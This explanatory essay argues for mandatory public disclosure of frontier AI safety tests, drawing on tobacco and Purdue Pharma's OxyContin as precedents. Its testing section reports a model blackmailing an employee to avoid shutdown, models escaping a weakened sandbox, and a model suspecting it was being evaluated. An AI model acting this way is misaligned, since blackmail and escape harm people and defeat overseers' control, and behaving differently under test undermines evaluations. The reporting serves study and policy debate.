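# Mandatory public disclosure of safety tests for frontier AI models, and the tobacco and opioid precedents

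## What is tested before release, and who sees the results

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. California's law on such models defines them as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In practice, the term covers the newest systems of a handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Developers run pre-release safety tests on a new model's dangerous abilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it. They then largely decide for themselves which results to publish. A disclosure duty, which is a legal obligation to reveal test results or discovered dangers to the public or to an authority, would limit that discretion.

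The case for mandatory disclosure draws on the history of the tobacco and opioid industries. In a 60 Minutes interview that CBS aired in November 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI firms could end up like cigarette or opioid companies that knew of dangers and kept quiet. He also said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (Rogelberg, 2026, *I'm deeply uncomfortable*). CBS News noted in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that Congress had not yet passed any law requiring commercial developers to test for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves.

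Ten months later, in September 2026, Amodei moved from warning about what AI firms might become to accusing them of what they had already done. "For too long the industry lied to people" about the risks, he said in the interview that CBS News published as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic had never done this but too much of the industry had. Amodei competes with the firms he accuses, and in CBS News's write-up of the interview he named no company and pointed to no hidden test result.

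Amodei's critics doubt his motive. When Anthropic publicised an AI-driven cyberattack that it had stopped in 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of seeking "regulatory capture" by scaring legislators into passing rules that would eliminate open-source models. Rogelberg wrote that others call Anthropic's openness about danger "safety theater", a charge Amodei denied. Whether the comparison with tobacco holds depends instead on what developers know about their models and when they know it, and most of that knowledge comes from their own tests.

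### One model from training to release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, but the company explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two have different safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

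Before release, Anthropic monitors such a model during training and reviews transcripts of its use inside the company, known as internal deployment, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic credits the new model with helping its engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations during prerelease testing. A model may therefore be doing real work, with access to company systems, before there is a public release to which a safety document could be attached.

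Testers look for different things depending on the developer's safety framework. This is a published policy that sets out which risks the developer tests for, which results count as dangerous, and what it does in response. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, explains the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could do the work of the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

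A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), reproduces Anthropic's account of one such evaluation of Mythos 5.2. The account comes from the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, results and safeguards (some developers call it a model card). Participants used the model to work on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and submitted reports for grading. The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within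 16 hours without the model's help.

Despite those figures, no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model persistently showed poor judgment. It cited literature that was only loosely relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. The company concluded that the model was highly capable at literature review and computational analysis but poor at telling which ideas were new and which details mattered. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, which is about replacing experts, because judgment is a large part of what experts provide.

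Thezvi agreed with that decision but complained about the method. The scores had gone up, and Anthropic had judged that they had not gone up enough, but nobody outside the company could say what score would have been enough. Anthropic had said it held the same judgment about Mythos 5.1 with some uncertainty. Readers of the card can see the evidence and Anthropic's conclusion, but they can't check that conclusion against a threshold set in advance.

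Tests of behaviour examine what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. In a well-known older test, Anthropic gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that the model was about to be shut down and that the only employee who could prevent it was having an affair. Claude wrote to him, threatening to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic told CBS News that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail, and that Claude no longer did so after the company made changes and repeated the test.

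Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, which it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be completed only by escaping the sandbox. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. However, the new model voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The fall from 39% to 3.1% may be a real improvement, but it may also be partly due to the model recognising tests, and the percentages alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

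Safeguards need their own tests. Fable 5.2 has classifiers, programs that screen requests and block risky ones, such as a request for code that exploits a security hole. An older model answers the blocked requests instead. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or arranging requests to get past the safeguards, and they also count false alarms. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

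System cards contain bad results, even though companies have an obvious reason to dwell on good ones. In the announcement *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic claimed the best scores of any model to date on its automated audit of behaviour. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which has the same date, it reported that the model, working as an agent without the commercial product's extra safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. A customer or legislator who read only the announcement's headline claim would have formed a more favourable impression of the model.

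Third-party evaluators, people or organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its claims, are also involved before release. For Mythos 5.2 they were the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body, Frontier Design, and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR's work gave thezvi an outside figure with which to dispute one of Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.2 did not cross another of its thresholds, which concerns how far AI speeds up the company's own research. Thezvi objected that METR had just estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. The central estimate is just short of a doubling, and in the Opus 5.5 card Anthropic had cited the lack of a sustained doubling as a reason for reassurance. However, METR's estimate refers to a different internal model, so the objection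 applies to Mythos 5.2 only if the two are as close in ability as thezvi believes.

Developers decide which outside testers get access to their models. The UK institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a Financial Times report that City AM cites in *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, although METR did test the model.

After seeing the results, the company decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Anthropic chose to release this model in a restricted version and a general one, and published the system card with the release. Other developers test and publish differently, and some do much less of both.

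### What a duty could cover, and who would receive it

"Disclosure" in a statute can refer to four things, including the testing policy and the test results. The testing policy, or safety framework, lists what the company has promised to look for, not what it found. A system card contains the results. California's law requires its own version of the system card, called a transparency report, when a developer releases a new frontier model.

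Developers also discover some dangers after release. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that it raised the estimate because of greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Anyone relying on the earlier assessment needed that correction, and a duty to disclose only on the day of release would not have required it.

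Finally, incidents are events that have already happened. California requires developers to report one serious category, the critical safety incident, to the state. Suppose a developer learns in March that a certain trick defeats its safeguards, and in May someone uses the trick to attack a hospital. Only the attack is an incident, so a law that covers incidents alone would let the developer stay silent until May.

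Anyone can read published test results, including rival firms and people who want to build a weapon, so some passages may need to be redacted, or removed, to protect security or trade secrets. A regulator can receive a fuller version in confidence and, if the law allows, demand more information. The public must then trust the regulator to read it and act on it.

An auditor can examine the model and the company's records directly. In September 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would give independent evaluators permanent "employee-like" access, and he compared such an evaluator to a food inspector, CBS News reported. When the interviewer objected that no inspector could keep up with the technology, Amodei answered that evaluators could say what pace they were able to follow, and that this might help set a speed limit for the industry, according to Infobae. His commitment is voluntary. If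 an auditor reports only to the company, the public learns nothing new, so a law that provides for audits must also specify who sees the findings.

A rule that only requires developers to publish test results does not require them to run any tests. A developer that never ran the biology exercise would have no biology result to report and would break no law. The rule also would not give anyone the power to block a release, so a company could publish a frightening result and release the model the next day.

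In a June 2026 essay, Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing and argued that, where a model presents unacceptable risks, "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment", as the Miami Herald reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. An executive order that President Trump had issued on 2 June only encouraged firms to share models voluntarily with government auditors. Amodei welcomed it as progress but made clear that he thought small steps were no longer adequate, according to Insurance Business in *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. A government could also adopt such measures separately, for example by ordering tests but keeping every result confidential, or by blocking models on evidence the public never sees.

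### Withholding, stopping and misdescribing

The charge in the tobacco and opioid comparison is suppression of research, a phrase that people use for three different acts.

Withholding means that a company has a finding and does not disclose it. An AI developer would do this if its biology exercise showed a model past the CB-2 threshold and it left the exercise out of the system card. Amodei described withholding in 2025 when he spoke of companies that knew and kept quiet, and it is the act that a duty to publish addresses most directly. It also leaves evidence, since the finding exists in somebody's files and a court or a former employee can reveal it.

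A company can also avoid disclosing a finding by stopping the research that would produce it, or by never starting. A duty to publish would then have no effect because there would be no results to publish, and only a duty to test would help. Suppression is also much harder to prove when a company stops research, because companies often do so for ordinary reasons such as cost and deadlines, and an outsider would need evidence of the motive.

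Misdescribing means giving a false or misleading account of what the research found, which a company can do even when every number it publishes is correct. If Anthropic had published the 3.1% escape rate but left out that the model often suspected it was being tested, readers would have been too reassured. Amodei's word in 2026, "lied", refers to this kind of conduct. A duty to publish can make misdescribing more tempting, since a company that must publish something may try to soften it. Readers usually cannot tell when a document is misleading, so catching it takes someone who has seen the underlying results, such as an auditor or a regulator with the power to demand them.

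## Tobacco: research the cigarette companies kept from the public

The public learned what cigarette companies had hidden mainly because lawsuits forced the companies to open their files. Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, examined those files at length in the US government's racketeering case against the companies. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that they had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in most of the areas the government alleged. Her ruling came more than fifty years after the scheme began.

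### The promise of 1954

Evidence that cigarettes were harmful was public before the companies organised against it. The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper on smoking and lung cancer in 1939, and an article in the Journal of the American Medical Association confirmed the association in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Late in 1953 researchers reported that painting tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice produced tumours, and the press covered the result widely.

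In mid-December 1953 the heads of most of the large cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to agree on a response. They turned to John W. Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, whose staff noted that the companies wanted a "pro-cigarettes" campaign. Hill convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, and that they could use science to sow doubt.

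On 4 January 1954 the companies placed an advertisement, the "Frank Statement", in more than 400 newspapers. They called smokers' health "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and announced a joint research body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They promised to tell the public what research found about the effects of smoking. In today's terms this was a voluntary disclosure commitment, and nobody outside the companies could check whether they kept it. The court later found that both this promise and the companies' promise to support disinterested research were fraudulent.

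Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, finished a survey of cancer research eleven months before the advertisement. He concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. R.J. Reynolds still signed the advertisement, which told readers that, according to distinguished authorities, there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes. Teague's survey drew on published papers and contained no secret data, but the company did not tell the public that its own chemist found those papers convincing.

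The companies also had their own findings on nicotine. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling "an addictive drug". He was writing about research that a Geneva laboratory had done for British American Tobacco, the parent company. A committee advising the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, had been meeting since November 1962 to review the evidence on smoking, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. Executives of the two companies decided not to send the committee the Geneva research.

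Yeaman also dismissed the industry's research committee as "a public relations gesture". The industry's lobby group, the Tobacco Institute, had publicly claimed in 1961 that nobody was more interested than the industry in "making public the true facts about tobacco and health". In November 1963, four months after Yeaman's memo, the institute announced that the companies were on a "crusade" to answer the questions about smoking. In March 1964, the companies renamed the research committee the Council for Tobacco Research and claimed that independent doctors and scientists would set its policy, but the court found that the companies controlled it.

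### Rats, levers and a withdrawn paper

In April 1980 Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, to set up an animal laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company wanted a nicotine substitute that would have the same rewarding effect on the brain without straining the heart. *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D.* is his account of his four years there, which he later gave as an unpaid government witness. Much of it is his own recollection some twenty years later, but company reports and letters in evidence support several of the main points.

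To compare a substitute with nicotine, DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele first had to measure how rewarding rats found nicotine. They used a standard method called self-administration. A rat with a tube in its vein sat in a chamber with two levers, one that delivered a dose of the drug and one that did nothing. If the rat began pressing the drug lever more often and kept doing so, the drug counted as a reinforcer.

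At least three earlier publications had reported that rats would self-administer nicotine. The earlier researchers had used food to induce the behaviour, which made it hard to tell whether the animals wanted the nicotine. DeNoble and Mele removed the food and delivered each dose over 3 to 4 seconds instead of 11 to 13. The rats still pressed the lever for nicotine, and they pressed more often when each press delivered a smaller dose.

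They then tested where in the body the effect arose. Rats given mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, did not self-administer nicotine, while rats given hexamethonium, which blocks nicotine's effects outside the brain and spinal cord, kept self-administering it. This indicated that nicotine's action on the brain caused the behaviour.

DeNoble stated the result's limits. The study used about 18 rats, and nicotine was a weak reinforcer compared with cocaine or amphetamine. (Alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats, so the comparison does not show how strongly nicotine affects people.) Self-administration is one sign of a drug's potential for abuse, but it can't by itself establish addiction. Separate experiments found no change in the rats' behaviour when the nicotine stopped.

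DeNoble asked for permission to publish in the autumn of 1982. Company scientists, managers and lawyers reviewed the manuscript, and in January 1983 the company let him send it to the journal Psychopharmacology. The journal accepted it after peer review and planned to print it that September. In July his managers told him to withdraw it. He recalled them saying that the work was sensitive and that head office thought the timing was wrong. They also cancelled his presentation at a scientific meeting.

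Senior executives knew about the experiments. When DeNoble presented the laboratory's work in New York in 1982, Ross Millhiser, one of the company's most senior officers, asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". In November 1983 the company's president watched a rat press a lever for nicotine and asked whether this meant nicotine was addictive, but a company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer.

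On 5 April 1984 DeNoble's manager praised the laboratory's work, then told him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals because Philip Morris was ending its animal research there that day. DeNoble was told that the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. When he returned the following week to open a safe, the cages, equipment and data were gone.

In 1985 DeNoble asked for permission to publish, and Philip Morris refused, citing a confidentiality agreement with no expiry date. In 1986 he submitted two papers without permission and, with Mele, presented some of the laboratory's results at two conferences. A company lawyer sent both men warning letters. One of the papers, on the parts of the brain that nicotine affects, was already in print. DeNoble withdrew the self-administration paper for the second time, and it had not appeared in a scientific journal when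 he testified.

Philip Morris did encourage DeNoble to publish one study, the one that found no effect when nicotine was stopped. In a memo supporting his promotion, his manager had called this result the most important for the company and the industry, because scientists then regarded withdrawal symptoms as a classic mark of dependence. Publishing only that study would have misled readers, even though its result was true. At this one laboratory, the company withheld findings, stopped the research and tried to misdescribe what it had found.

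### How lawyers handled the science

American law lets clients keep confidential exchanges with their lawyers out of court, and it gives similar protection to material that lawyers prepare for litigation. Cigarette companies tried to extend this protection, known as privilege, to scientific work.

Lawyers helped direct the industry's joint research. Kessler traced their involvement in "special projects" at the Council for Tobacco Research, and in "special accounts" through which law firms paid for research and expert witnesses. Lawyers at Brown & Williamson had scientific reports from British American Tobacco sent to them so that the company could claim its counsel needed the reports for litigation. In 1985 one of its lawyers, J. Kendrick Wells, marked biological research for removal from the files as "deadwood" and advised against making any notes about the removal.

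Philip Morris's lawyers spent about six months of 1983 reviewing and copying the papers in DeNoble's laboratory. His managers also asked him to write reviews of public health bodies' statements on addiction as if he were an outside academic, leaving out the company's own findings. They wanted a response ready in case someone had to speak publicly. A spokesman could have used the reviews to answer questions about the science without revealing the rat experiments.

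Lawyers also commissioned work that suited the companies. In March 1994 Philip Morris's law firm, Covington & Burling, ordered a report on cigarette additives from six toxicologists, who concluded that the ingredients were not hazardous as used, according to *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered*.

Privilege does not protect a scientific fact merely because a lawyer has heard it, and it does not protect communications that further a fraud. But an opponent must still learn that a document exists and persuade a judge to look at it. An AI developer could have outside counsel commission a safety investigation and then claim privilege over the results, so legislators drafting a disclosure duty need to specify whether it covers such work.

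### How the files became public

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a congressional subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. DeNoble had already told investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that he was bound by a secrecy agreement. Philip Morris agreed to release him from it, and two weeks after the executives testified, he described his experiments to the same subcommittee.

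The Brown & Williamson papers, which included Yeaman's memo, came from a leak. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had copied thousands of pages while sorting its documents. In May 1994 a box of them reached Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. The company sued to recover them and lost, and the university put them online in 1995.

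Litigation uncovered far more documents. Minnesota and a health insurer sued the industry in 1994 and obtained more than 30 million pages through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. The judge also ordered the release of thousands of documents that the companies had claimed were privileged. The case went to trial in January 1998, and the companies settled in May for more than $6 billion, before the jury reached a verdict. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* reports that in November the companies signed a master settlement with 46 states that required the industry to pay $206 billion over 25 years.

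The two settlements of 1998 and the later federal ruling require the companies to make documents from smoking and health cases public. The University of California, San Francisco, keeps these documents in an online archive. The archive is incomplete because the companies still withhold some documents as privileged or as trade secrets. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* lists this as a limitation of its evidence.

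The federal government sued the companies in September 1999, and a year later the judge let the racketeering claims proceed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In August 2006 the judge held that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She found that they had suppressed research, destroyed documents and manipulated nicotine to increase addiction. The warning letters to DeNoble and Mele were among the 148 racketeering acts in the case.

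The judge found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes, although DeNoble believed that Philip Morris had abandoned progress towards a safer one. Where she did find fraud, she could compare what executives told the public with what they and their staff had written privately. In September 2026, Amodei accused the AI industry of lying but offered no such comparison.

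An appeals court upheld the finding of liability in 2009. It held that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect deliberately false statements and that a court may order companies to publish truthful corrections, according to *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* from Tobacco Control Laws. The companies had to start running the corrections on their websites by June 2018 and on cigarette packs by that November, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids timeline *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*. Shops began displaying them in 2023, seventeen years after the original ruling.

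### What companies must now give the FDA

In 2009 Congress passed the Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA authority over tobacco products. It amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, whose Section 904 (*Submission of health information to the Secretary* in the U.S. Code) now requires companies to submit lists of ingredients and harmful constituents for each brand, along with details of its nicotine. They must also hand over all documents developed after 22 June 2009 that relate to the health, toxicological, behavioural or physiological effects of their products. Companies must submit all of this at least 90 days before a new product goes on the market.

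The FDA can also request research documents that companies don't routinely submit, including underlying data and research that a company merely possesses. It can request marketing research and documents about whether available technology could make products less harmful.

The duty would clearly cover DeNoble's experiments if a company ran them today. In *Health Document Submission Requirements for Tobacco Products (Revised)* (2023), the FDA interprets the law to cover animal studies, addiction information and products still in development, and it counts separately saved drafts as documents. A manager could still withdraw a paper from a journal, but the company would have to give the FDA the manuscript and the underlying study.

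The FDA has collected much less than the statute allows. Under the 2023 guidance, issued more than thirteen years after the law passed, it enforces the submission requirement only for documents that companies developed between 23 June and 31 December 2009, a period of about six months. Companies must preserve later documents, which the FDA says it intends to collect at some future date. The duty to preserve still has value, because a company would break the law if it destroyed those documents, as Philip Morris apparently destroyed DeNoble's data.

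The public is entitled to less information than the FDA. The agency must publish a list of harmful constituents by brand and quantity, in a form that is understandable and not misleading to lay readers. It does not have to publish the companies' research, and the law forbids it to release trade secrets or confidential commercial information to the public, though it may share such material with Congress or the courts in certain circumstances. Section 904 also does not require companies to carry out any particular study, so a company could close a laboratory, as Philip Morris did in 1984, without violating it.

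### Secrecy and manufactured doubt

Cigarette companies hid some research findings from the public and manufactured doubt about others that were already public. A duty to publish test results addresses these two tactics to different degrees.

Secrecy did little to keep people from learning that smoking caused lung cancer. The main studies were in medical journals by 1950, and Teague relied on publications that any doctor could have read. Some of the early disagreement was genuine; Kessler found that scientists reached no consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. After that the companies had little scientific basis for claiming doubt, but in December 1965 the Tobacco Institute still called it an "open question" whether smoking caused disease.

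Keeping documents private helped the companies sustain that position. If R.J. Reynolds had published Teague's survey, smokers would have known that a cigarette company's own scientist accepted the evidence linking smoking to cancer, and the Frank Statement would have been much harder to believe. Disclosure can therefore weaken a campaign of doubt even when, as in this case, it adds nothing to the science.

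Secrecy played a larger role in the case of nicotine addiction. The Surgeon General's committee, which never received the Geneva research, classed smoking in 1964 as a habit and not an addiction. A Surgeon General's report did not declare nicotine addictive until 1988, a quarter of a century after Yeaman had written that it was. In court, the companies argued that smokers had chosen freely. The Tobacco Institute recognized in an internal memo, quoted in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, that the companies could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. Philip Morris conceded only in 1997 that smoking was addictive "under some definitions".

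It is uncertain how much sooner the public would have understood addiction. DeNoble's paper would have improved on studies already in print, and the 1988 conclusion came without it, so publishing it in 1983 could have brought that conclusion forward by five years at most. The Geneva research might have made a greater difference because it was available much earlier, although the committee could have read it and still reached the same verdict.

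Outsiders depended on the companies most for information about product design. Epidemiologists could follow smokers for decades without learning why a manufacturer had chosen a particular blend. The industry did not publish a list of its 599 cigarette ingredients until August 1994. DeNoble's laboratory had found that nicotine and acetaldehyde, another substance in smoke, had a stronger effect on rats together than separately. He testified that executives asked for the most reinforcing ratio of the two, and that staff gave acetaldehyde a code name. He did not know whether Philip Morris ever used the finding in a cigarette. Another group at the company studied how smokers compensate, such as by drawing harder on a weaker cigarette, which bore directly on whether "light" brands were any safer.

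AI is more like this last case than the lung cancer one. Outside researchers can test a released model, much as scientists could buy cigarettes and study smokers. They cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, or examine its training records, unless the company gives them access.

It is harder to measure how much harm cigarette companies added by spreading doubt. A Brown & Williamson executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product", which shows intent but doesn't show how much effect the doubt had. Smokers had other reasons to discount the evidence, including their addiction. The same problem arises in *Tobacco Company Efforts*, a study of how companies tried to shape a scientific report on reducing the harm from tobacco. It found extensive coordination among industry scientists, lawyers and executives, but could not prove from the documents that this changed the report's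 conclusions.

A publication duty would not have prevented much of the doubt campaign, because the companies ran it openly through press releases and research grants. Technology firms also fund academic research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare this funding with the tobacco industry's and argue that both industries use it to appear socially responsible and to influence universities' decisions. They add that funding can influence the questions individual scientists ask and help a company find academics receptive to its views.

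The comparison concerns influence over outside researchers, and is not evidence that technology firms hold suppressed findings like DeNoble's. But it does reveal a way around a disclosure law, since an AI developer could publish all its own test results while paying for outside research that draws attention away from the worrying ones. Readers could judge that research better if they knew who funded it, but a law that covered only the developer's own tests would not require this to be disclosed.

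## Opioids: what Purdue Pharma knew about OxyContin

Purdue Pharma needed a regulator's permission to sell its painkiller OxyContin, unlike cigarette companies during the decades when they misled the public. The FDA approved the drug in December 1995 after reviewing Purdue's clinical studies, and also approved the wording of the label. Purdue then misled doctors about how addictive the drug was.

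OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid with about the same potential for abuse as morphine. Ordinary oxycodone tablets release the drug at once, and patients in Purdue's trials took them every six hours. OxyContin releases the drug slowly, so patients take it every twelve hours. Most of what is firmly established about Purdue's early conduct comes from the *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2007), filed in the US District Court for the Western District of Virginia. The Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliated firm, signed it when pleading guilty to a felony. Prosecutors and the company agreed on the text, so it contains what Purdue was prepared to admit and may omit some of what the government suspected.

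### A belief on the label

OxyContin's 1995 label included an unattributed claim that delayed absorption, which the drug provided, "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue later admitted that it had no clinical studies showing that OxyContin was less addictive than other painkillers, less open to abuse, or less likely to cause tolerance (the need for rising doses) and withdrawal. In its application to the FDA, Purdue had claimed none of these advantages, only that OxyContin taken every twelve hours was as safe and effective as ordinary oxycodone taken every six.

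The FDA's medical reviews, completed in October 1995 with Purdue's help, were no more favourable. On safety, the reviewer expected the two forms of oxycodone to have similar opioid effects and wrote, "I would not allow a 'better' claim." The effectiveness review cited some evidence of milder short-term side effects in some patients, but not enough to support a claim of superiority. The only significant advantage Purdue had shown was that patients took fewer doses. Seven weeks later the FDA approved a label with the sentence about abuse.

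That sentence was useful for marketing OxyContin. Early in 1995, Purdue had commissioned focus groups with forty doctors to learn whether they would prescribe the drug for pain not caused by cancer. Some doctors worried about addiction, and the market researchers reported that the drug's "biggest negative" was its potential for abuse. Purdue supervisors told sales representatives to use the label's sentence in their pitch. Some representatives told doctors it meant that OxyContin gave no "buzz" and could help them "weed out" addicts.

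The Los Angeles Times reported in 2016 that Purdue also had evidence against its twelve-hour schedule. In an early trial in Puerto Rico, Purdue gave OxyContin to 90 women recovering from surgery, and about half needed more medication before the twelve hours were up. The newspaper found that when doctors complained that the drug wore off early, Purdue's representatives urged them to prescribe stronger doses rather than more frequent ones. Purdue answered that the FDA had approved the twelve-hour schedule. The approval is compatible with the trial results, since a drug may work for twelve hours on average and still leave many patients in pain before the next dose.

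### Crushed tablets and redrawn graphs

A slow-release tablet protects against abuse only while it stays intact. Purdue's testing found that a drug abuser could extract about 68% of the oxycodone from a crushed 10 mg tablet for injection. Purdue still trained its sales representatives to believe that extraction was harder with OxyContin, and they told some doctors this.

The agreed statement gives no extraction figure for ordinary tablets, so the 68% result alone does not disprove a claim that OxyContin was relatively hard to abuse. But few doctors who heard the claim would have guessed that two-thirds of the drug could be recovered so easily. Purdue admitted that the supervisors and employees who promoted OxyContin this way intended to defraud or mislead.

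Purdue's staff also misrepresented data on blood levels. In October 1995 the company asked the FDA's marketing division to comment on launch materials in which it claimed that OxyContin gave "fewer 'peaks and valleys'" than immediate-release oxycodone. The accompanying graph showed only OxyContin, on a logarithmic scale, which makes swings look smaller. The FDA suggested that Purdue plot both drugs so that readers could compare them. In January 1996 Purdue replied that it had deleted the claim.

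Purdue revived the claim in sales training. In December 1998 a pharmacist hired by the company showed all its district sales managers a graph that did not come from the clinical data. He told them, falsely, that OxyContin's steadier blood levels led to less euphoria and less potential for abuse. From 1999 some new representatives drew their own versions of the graph during training at headquarters, and until mid-2001 some representatives used similar graphs with doctors. The FDA had objected to a weaker version of this argument in writing, but it was not present when Purdue's staff made the stronger one.

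### Withdrawal symptoms in the osteoarthritis study

Purdue's handling of one study of osteoarthritis patients comes closest to the withholding of test results that a disclosure law would target. The study included scheduled breaks from OxyContin, called respite periods. In January 1997 Purdue reported to the FDA that no investigator had recorded "withdrawal syndrome" during a break. In the same report it disclosed that 28 patients (26%) had symptoms during at least one break, most often nervousness, insomnia, nausea, pain, anxiety, depression and diarrhoea.

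Those symptoms can be signs of withdrawal, but some can also accompany returning pain. In February 1999 staff at an affiliated company in the United Kingdom sent Purdue an analysis that weighed both explanations. They listed eight patients in the osteoarthritis study and eleven in a second study whose symptoms might have come from withdrawal. One patient in the second study had needed treatment for withdrawal. The staff warned that they might be overcounting, but thought it "safer to over report, than under report this potential problem".

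Purdue employees then helped write an article about the osteoarthritis study, which a medical journal published in March 2000. The article described two patients who had withdrawal symptoms after abruptly stopping doses of 60 mg and 70 mg a day. It also reported nervousness in nine patients and insomnia in eight during the scheduled breaks. However, because no "withdrawal syndrome" was reported during those breaks, the article concluded that patients taking less than 60 mg a day could stop without tapering the dose.

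Two months later Purdue's medical services department passed on a report of a patient who could not stop taking 10 mg every twelve hours without withdrawal symptoms. That is 20 mg a day, a third of the article's threshold. The department said it had received at least three such calls in two days. On 26 June Purdue sent the article to its entire sales force with a "marketing tip" that repeated the conclusion about stopping without tapering.

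In February 2001 Purdue supervisors received a new review of the withdrawal data. The reviewers had read the comments recorded for every patient and found that eleven of the 106 who had entered the study reported possible withdrawal during the breaks. In March an employee asked whether the data were worth writing up, or whether this would "add to the current negative press and should be deferred". A supervisor replied, "I would not write it up at this point." Between the day the review arrived and the end of June, Purdue distributed 10,615 more copies of the article to sales representatives.

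The article is still in the literature. In July 2026 a group of doctors and researchers asked the journal, now called JAMA Internal Medicine, to retract it. Their letter (Kolodny 2026) attributes Purdue's silence to fear of bad publicity. The emails support that explanation but don't prove it, because it was the employee who raised the worry about publicity, and the supervisor gave no reason for his answer.

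The journal refused to retract the article and told Retraction Watch that it had seen no evidence of fabricated or falsified data (*JAMA journal won't retract oxycodone paper despite author request, citing no 'falsification'*). Roy Fleischmann, one of the article's authors, signed the retraction request and then withdrew his support, saying the manuscript was "100% accurate". Earlier, he had told Kolodny about testifying to a grand jury that he had not received all the information he needed to write the article correctly. Both statements could be true if the article accurately reported the information its authors were given. Other publications have cited the article 247 times, and the journal's version still carries no warning about the evidence that has been in a public court file since 2007.

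### Two guilty pleas and a bankruptcy

A prosecutor told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a federal judge accepted the first guilty plea on 20 July 2007. Purdue Frederick admitted misbranding, which means selling a drug with false or misleading labelling. Labelling legally includes brochures and other sales material. The company agreed to pay $600 million. Purdue had received about $2.8 billion from OxyContin sales between January 1996 and June 2001. Its three top executives also pleaded guilty, but to a lesser offence that did not require proof that they knew about the fraud.

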